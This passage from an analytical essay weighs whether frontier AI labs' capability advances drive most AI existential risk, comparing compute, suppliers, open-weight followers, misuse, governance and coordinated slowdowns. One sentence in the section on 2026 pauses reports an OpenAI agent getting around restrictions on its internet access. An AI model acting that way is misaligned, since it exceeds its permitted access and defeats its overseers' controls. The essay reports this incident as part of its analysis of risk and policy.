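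Some safeguards also involve steps that AI can't easily speed up. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away, and the safeguard against it needs 12 months of research followed by 12 months to pass a law and install the defence, so it would be ready just in time. If AI then doubles the speed of both capability research and safety research, the ability arrives after 12 months, but the safeguard takes 18, because only its research phase gets shorter. Even if safety research were instant, the safeguard would be ready only just in time, unless people started on the law and the installation before the research was finished.

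## Other candidates for the main driver

If a lab develops a dangerous ability six months before the law that would have contained it, people can blame the lab for moving quickly, the legislature for moving slowly, the companies that sold the lab its chips, or the criminal who used the ability. Slow legislation, chip sales and criminal misuse are therefore alternatives to the frontier labs' advances as the main driver of the risk.

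The same risk can be attributed to more than one driver, so another candidate lowers the labs' attributable fraction only if it acts independently of frontier capability, causing risk that would remain without the labs' advances. If the total risk is 10% and 2 percentage points of it would remain, the labs' fraction is at most 80%, and if 6 points would remain, it is at most 40%.

### Computing power and better algorithms

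Developers improve AI by using more computing power (compute) and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much each contributes by comparing 809 language models' scores on a difficult multiple-choice test with their training compute, release dates and developers. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025.

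Compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements that spread across the whole industry made compute only about 7.5 times as effective. Algorithms matter much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Roughly speaking, the developers with the most compute reach a new ability first, and the pace of algorithmic progress determines how soon others can reach it with less.

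These figures may understate the role of newer methods. The data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which could miss much of the reinforcement learning used to train recent agents.

Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. By one earlier estimate, better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

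Much of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The exact numbers are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

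If they are right, much of the algorithmic progress would have been worth far less without growing budgets for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. With less compute, they might have found different ones. In either case, dividing the credit between compute and algorithms may make no more sense than dividing the credit for the chickens' yellow legs between genes and corn.

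### Chip makers, cloud companies and investors

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five companies for their compute.

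Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Without investors willing to fund that growth, the company could not have bought nearly as much.

The suppliers' attributable fraction is probably close to the labs', because removing either group would stop most of the same advances. This doesn't reduce the labs' fraction, since chips pose no risk until someone trains or runs a model on them. Google is in both groups because it owns the chips and builds Gemini.

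The suppliers are a more serious candidate on the policy reading. A regulator could deal with a handful of companies and count physical equipment, which is easier than monitoring ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of large-scale algorithms as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on compute. But Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs. A general cap on chips would therefore affect many other users, and the labs might outbid them for the remaining chips. A better-targeted limit would apply to the largest training runs, which would mean regulating the labs as well as their suppliers.

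### Academic research

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of their pioneering work at universities, so without academic research there might be no frontier labs, but that doesn't mean academics drive the risk today. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so most universities can't do similar work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models.

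Academics still help spread ideas. A small team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Frontier labs also follow the academic literature. But if academic AI research stopped, the labs would still have their compute and many of the best researchers.

### Followers and open-weight models

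Many of the labs' closest followers are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Estimates of how far they lag come mostly from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Models | Ability | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General | About 3 months |
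| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The gap has narrowed since AISI measured a lag in cyber capabilities of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested only two models this time, and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, considers GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The lag could still be short, because a few months of progress now makes a large difference.

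Benchmarks can overstate the abilities of trailing labs' models when those labs train specifically for the tests. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

Followers increase the danger of misuse more than you would expect from their lag, because safeguards are much harder to maintain on an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor private copies, ban a user or withdraw the model, and people with the parameters can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.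 On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack.

Whether followers are independent of the labs depends on how much they could achieve alone. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the compute might keep up:

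- It could invent better algorithms faster. This seems unlikely, because testing algorithms requires compute and richer companies can pay more for talent.
- It could copy the leaders' discoveries. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. However, the leaders can copy followers too.
- It could train on the outputs of the leaders' models, a practice people loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

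Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. Distillation also works less well for small models. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argues that distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and that Moonshot succeeded by scaling up known methods well. This is a good reason not to treat follower labs as mere copyists. But the leading labs may have shown which methods were worth scaling, so Moonshot could have depended on those labs without using their models' outputs.

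Even an independent follower might only reach the frontier labs' level later, and the speed of algorithmic progress determines how much later. A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, puts the recent factor at 16 to 60. A developer with a hundredth of a frontier lab's compute would need about four years to match the lab's current model under the common estimate, and between 13 and 20 months under the paper's.

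Removing the followers would do little to reduce the risk of a frontier lab losing control of its own system. It could reduce the risk of misuse much more, because attackers would then have to get past the safeguards on closed models. Followers could therefore account for most of the risk only if most of the risk came from misuse.

### Malicious users

Many researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about AI systems with the wrong aims. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the greatest risk from AI over the next ten years, as reported in Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Misuse by people came first with 37.9%, followed by structural effects such as concentrated power and weakened institutions with 28.2%, and misaligned systems with 20.4%. About two thirds of the researchers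 therefore chose misuse or structural effects.

Those percentages represent about 39, 29 and 21 people. The respondents had published or contributed to AI research, but they worked in very different fields, and Playtech cautions that they don't represent a scientific consensus. The question also wasn't about extinction, and misuse included disinformation, which is much less likely than a biological weapon to end humanity's future. Nearly 64% of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so many of those who put misuse first may also fear loss of control.

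The way a survey groups its answers matters too. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in the survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their chief worry, 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. Misuse is ahead of existential risk there as well, but far below 38%.

Security practitioners give misuse a higher priority. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security practitioners between April and July 2026, and 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the US. In private, almost all the AI leaders interviewed for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) named a killer pathogen as their greatest fear. They worry that advanced models could help someone create one before governments and companies perfect ways to detect and stop it. Axios calls this plausible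 but not likely.

Stuart Russell has warned about loss of control for years, but he told the news agency AFP that he considers misuse the greater risk for the next year or two. His comments, which appear in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, are consistent with his longer-term worry because he thinks current systems are not an existential threat by themselves. If, for example, misuse carried an existential risk of 0.01% every year, while loss of control carried none for five years and 0.05% a year after that, misuse would account for all the risk over the next two years but only about a sixth of it over the century.

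Malicious use is only partly independent of frontier advances, because some attackers would need a model that doesn't exist yet. Those who could start a pandemic without AI aren't part of the risk from AI. The independent part of the risk comes from people who can already do more damage with a downloaded model than they could without one, and it would remain if every lab stopped work today. That part is probably growing with each new open-weight release, but the trial with novice biologists and the difficulty of killing isolated survivors suggest that it is still mostly a risk of disasters from which humanity could recover.

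If "main driver" means the best target for policy, malicious users are a poor candidate because nobody can reliably find them all in advance. Measures that make their plans fail are more promising. Screening DNA orders, for example, works against someone with an old model, a new one or none, so it can reduce the risk whatever the labs do.

### Armed forces and governments

Governments are the clearest example of a driver that is independent of capability advances, because even if AI progress stopped, a government could still start a nuclear war on bad AI advice. Better models might reduce this danger if they gave more accurate advice.

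If RAND is right about the existing arsenal, this independent risk is existential mainly because survivors might never rebuild. A permanent dictatorship would need much more capable AI, so governments would create that risk through advances in capability.

A government can therefore be the main driver of one route and only a contributor to another. This matters to donors because cutting nuclear arsenals would do very little to prevent a coup that relied on AI surveillance and robots.

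### Hasty deployment and weak governance

Better laws, more safety work and slower releases could reduce the risk at any level of capability. The best attempt to measure by how much is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025.

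For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome over the next five years, first if organisations and governments continued as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the five risks most clearly relevant to existential catastrophe. Its last column gives the attributable fraction for the lack of those efforts.

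| Risk | Chance if practices don't change | Chance with pragmatic efforts | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Weak governance therefore accounts for roughly half of each risk in the experts' opinion. Since the second scenario assumes only pragmatic measures, an all-out effort might reduce the risks further. But its description was so brief that the experts may have imagined very different policies. The researchers also point out that the largest risks had the most room to fall, so a big reduction doesn't necessarily mean a risk is easy to fix.

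These estimates are for catastrophic outcomes, defined as those causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to things like democracy, so they are not estimates of existential risk. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. Many of the experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they rated only risks within their own expertise, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

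The study can't show whether weak governance matters more than capability, because its experts never considered a world in which capability stopped growing. The 80% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is a comparison of rapid and slow progress, but it concerns a much deadlier event over a longer period. Ranking the two causes would require one group of experts to estimate the same outcome with and without each cause.

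The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, on a scale from one to five. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, had median ratings of four or five for nearly every risk. Members of the public, who were among the most vulnerable, mostly had ratings of two or three. Companies that supply compute and data also had comparatively low ratings, even though compute is important to progress at the frontier.

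These ratings are weak evidence about causes, because the experts gave a single answer that combined an organisation's duty to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm. A regulator could get a five because preventing the harm is its job. One expert called developers and other organisations near the start of the process "the best point of intervention", which is close to the policy reading. But the study didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

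Hasty deployment is a narrower candidate than weak governance. A rule delaying public releases would give people more time to find problems in a model, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Safety rules would also have to apply to training and internal use to cover that danger.

Existing rules are often narrower still. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far. One respondent quoted in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* expected safety to remain secondary to rapid development unless someone clearly assessed the risks. Russell wants governments to license AI as they do aviation and medicine, but he told AFP that it might take a Chernobyl-scale disaster to make them act.

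### Which rivals could displace the labs

The table applies the three readings to each rival. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and those in the last two columns are especially uncertain.

| Rival | Independent of further frontier advances? | Would the risk be negligible without it? | Could it account for more than half the risk? | Could acting on it reduce the risk most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
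| Chip makers, cloud companies and investors | No | Only if existing models and weapons pose a negligible risk | Yes, largely the same risk as the labs' advances | Yes, if limits cover large training runs |
| Academic research | No | No | Unlikely from now on | Unlikely |
| Followers and open-weight developers | Partly | No, because a leading lab could still lose control | Only if misuse dominates | Possibly, for misuse |
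| Malicious users | Partly, through existing models | No, because loss of control would remain | Only if misuse dominates | Possibly in the next few years |
| Armed forces and governments, as users | Yes for nuclear war, mostly no for permanent dictatorship | No | Unlikely, unless war or seizures of power dominate | Possibly, for nuclear war |
| Hasty deployment | Mostly no | No, because internal use is also dangerous | Unclear | Only with rules for internal use |
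| Weak regulation and safety spending | Mostly no | Only if good safeguards would almost always work | Yes, with a large overlap | Yes, if effective measures exist |

Of the other candidates, compute and weak governance could account for the largest shares of the risk, but they mostly contribute to it through frontier capability. They could be better targets for policy even if the labs' advances account for more than half the risk. The labs' share would fall below half only if most of the risk came from independent sources, namely existing weapons, existing models and developers behind the frontier working alone.

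War and existing models look more likely to cause a global catastrophe than a permanent one, so the most serious challenge to the frontier labs' share of the risk comes from the developers trailing them. If those developers could reach dangerous capabilities without the frontier labs' discoveries, and did so before anyone had better safeguards, the share of the risk attributable to the frontier labs could be small even though capability advances caused nearly all of it.

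## Whether the risk would fall if the labs slowed down

A slowdown at the frontier might achieve very little if trailing developers can reach dangerous capabilities on their own. The effect also depends on whether one researcher resigns, one lab stops, or all the leading labs slow down together. A good argument about one of these cases may not hold for the others.

### One researcher leaves

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, gives arguments for and against working at a lab in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Safety researchers inside a lab can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders. Some jobs, such as protecting model parameters from theft, may reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it. A responsible lab can also influence its rivals. After Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar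 ones.

The main argument against working at a lab is that most jobs there, including sales and recruitment, speed up progress and leave everyone less time to prepare. High pay also makes it hard to quit, and people tend to absorb their colleagues' opinions. 80,000 Hours advises against most jobs outside safety, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed. In 2024 it treated work done after pretraining as less of a concern, but reinforcement learning has since become central to training agents, so the distinction between pretraining and later work is less useful now.

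80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument, sometimes made by applicants, that someone else would do the job anyway, because a company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries are also a sign that talent is scarce.

One person's contribution is still small. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more adds 1/6,000. But if all 6,000 contribute equally, and stopping their work would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, one departure would cut it by about 1 in 120,000, or 69,000 expected deaths. If a replacement did 90% of the work, the figure would still be nearly 7,000. The same arithmetic applies to a safety researcher who makes alignment very slightly more likely to succeed, so the important question is whether a particular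 job raises or lowers the risk.

Critics think that even safety jobs at the labs usually raise the risk. They argue that much of the labs' safety research makes models more useful or gives the labs an excuse to keep scaling, that new employees can't slow a lab down, and that anyone good enough to get hired could do good research elsewhere. One reply is that outside research achieves nothing unless somebody at the lab understands it well enough to apply it. The critics are more convincing about general alignment research, which can improve products, than about security, which mostly protects models from theft.

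None of this helps much with the policy reading, because one researcher's effect is tiny whether the labs' advances cause most of the risk or hardly any.

### One lab stops

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. People still dispute whether this meant pausing even if rivals carried on. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that it would have been odd to promise a delay with an unstated exception for that case.

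Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. The argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes roughly like this:

1. The total risk depends on what all developers do, not just one.
2. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards, others might carry on without strong ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
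5. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing"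 in other cases too.

The policy ties "highly capable" to the threshold for faster AI research, which Anthropic told investors in November it had met. The first commitment therefore seems to depend only on whether Anthropic is far enough ahead, which makes it weakest when competition is fiercest. Anthropic probably isn't far enough ahead, because OpenAI is so close.

The first premise of Anthropic's argument is true, but in the second Anthropic treats its rivals' behaviour as more fixed than it seems. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. If companies copy each other's safeguards, some might also copy a pause, or the decision to abandon one. The third premise matters only if the next developer is less careful. The fourth is partly right. A lab that stopped would lose revenue, but it could keep studying its existing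 models.

The argument also leaves out the risk a lab adds by continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic makes up for this by encouraging other companies to adopt responsible practices, which he says works best when Anthropic is ahead but still works to some extent when it is behind.

A halt by the leading lab alone would delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next developer, unless that developer relied on the leader's discoveries or also slowed down once it had less competition. For example, if the leader would develop a dangerous ability in 12 months and the next lab in 15, a halt by the leader would delay the ability by three months. The delay could be even shorter if the leader's staff and chips moved to its rivals.

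Anthropic is therefore probably right that stopping alone would gain little time. But even three months would be worth something if the next lab were equally careful, so stopping wouldn't necessarily make the world less safe. On the policy reading, one lab halting alone is a weak measure unless that lab is far ahead or others follow. Stopping all the labs might still achieve a lot, as in the earlier example of the three interchangeable labs.

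### How competition affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*.

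A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The enmity, *e*, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses:

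s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

More rivals mean less safety, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

If all the capabilities are public, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. This isn't worth doing if it would get at least as much from letting the leader win, which pays (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore choose:

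s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know more, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas uncertain teams are more cautious. The average risk is just as high if each team knows only its own capability. Real labs publish many of their test scores, so they are probably closer to the last column.

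The model also shows why one team halting alone can raise or lower the risk. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and *e* is 1. The leader is ahead by only 0.1, so the risk is 90%. If the leader drops out, the second team leads by 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. But if the capabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the risk rises from 60% to 90% when the leader drops out, because the second team leads by only 0.1. Anthropic's argument fits the second case better than the first.

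These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, treats safety purely as a cost and doesn't allow teams to make binding agreements. In reality, customers may prefer a safer product, and an outside inspector could check whether rivals are keeping their promises. Still, the model suggests that reducing hostility can matter as much as gaining a lead. For example, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 10% if *e* is 1, but 50% if *e* is 0.2.

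### The leading labs slow together

An agreement among the leading labs to slow down would largely remove the problem of replacement, because the nearest rivals would slow down too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for such an agreement in September because of the attack on Hugging Face and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name from AI company employees.

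His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Some forms of the second are legally difficult without government support.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country and company joined. Zvi also complains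 that evaluators aren't getting the full access the labs promised, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

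One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thinks earlier years matter too. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI or 10 years with it, and humanity would survive for only five years after inventing AGI. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, so they would need at least 10 years beforehand to do the other half. Amodei is probably right that experiments are more useful now, but some work might not fit into a year or two however good the models are.

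#### Stored-up progress

A slowdown could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the supply of AI chips grows fourfold each year, and labs stop training larger models for two years while the chips pile up. When they resume, they could increase their training compute 16-fold almost at once. Researchers would have had two more years, but no chance to study models of intermediate size. 80,000 Hours discusses this possibility, known as a hardware overhang. It notes that OpenAI has used similar reasoning to defend rapid development, although Altman's plans to build far more computing capacity undermine that defence.

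The objection is strongest against a complete halt that ends all at once. If labs slowed down, they would still build some intermediate models, and a limit on the pace of development could prevent a sudden jump afterwards. Chips might also accumulate more slowly, since companies buy them partly because they expect to profit from better models. Algorithmic improvements could accumulate unused too, but if many of them show a benefit only at large scale, researchers would find fewer while large training runs were paused.

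#### China

American labs as a group face the same limit as a lone lab. By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed and didn't depend on American discoveries, an American halt would delay the frontier by about seven months. If American labs halved their speed instead, Chinese developers would catch up after 14 months, and the delay would again be about seven months. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two.

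He wants to extend the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. These measures could gain much more than seven months if Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips and models. Zvi thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would advance the frontier much further if it caught up.

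But measures that extend the lead may make an agreement less likely. According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". In terms of the race model, the restrictions increase the leader's advantage but may also increase enmity, so their overall effect on safety is unclear.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the US and China has three dangers: the other side might win, fear of falling behind might lead to war, and both might lose control of AI. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an American sprint could provoke it to compete. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This falls far short of a limit on training, but it makes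 further cooperation a little easier to imagine.

### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

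OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so it had presumably resumed at least some of this work.

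Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Mac and 9to5Google reported. Companies usually develop models for months before releasing them, so these dates don't show whether rivals sped up or slowed down in response.

The pauses are weak evidence about existential risk because nobody could have observed their effect on it. If the risk were 1% a year, eliminating it for two weeks would lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.04 percentage points. OpenAI and Anthropic were also changing their safeguards at the time, so even a fall in ordinary incidents wouldn't show that slowing down caused it.

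The pauses are better evidence about competition. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, less than a week after it restarted the delayed run. A short, partial pause evidently didn't stop OpenAI from competing, but we can infer little from that about what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year.

### What a delay costs

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a slowdown that postponed the improvement by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths, the same as the expected deaths from a 0.36% risk of extinction.

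On those assumptions, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should accept the delay if it removes at least 7% of that risk, but someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should accept it only if it removes at least about 72%. Counting future generations could strengthen the case for waiting, while counting lost economic growth and prolonged poverty would weaken it. The example exaggerates the medical harm of a delay, because slower progress on new models wouldn't stop scientists and hospitals from using existing ones.

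For people who already think the risk is several per cent, a coordinated slowdown is a serious candidate for the most effective policy. It would reduce the risk more than any other policy only if the agreement held, other countries didn't close the gap, and safety researchers used the extra time well. If the time didn't lead to better safeguards, the slowdown would mostly postpone the danger. The case for a slowdown is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that all three conditions are likely to be met.
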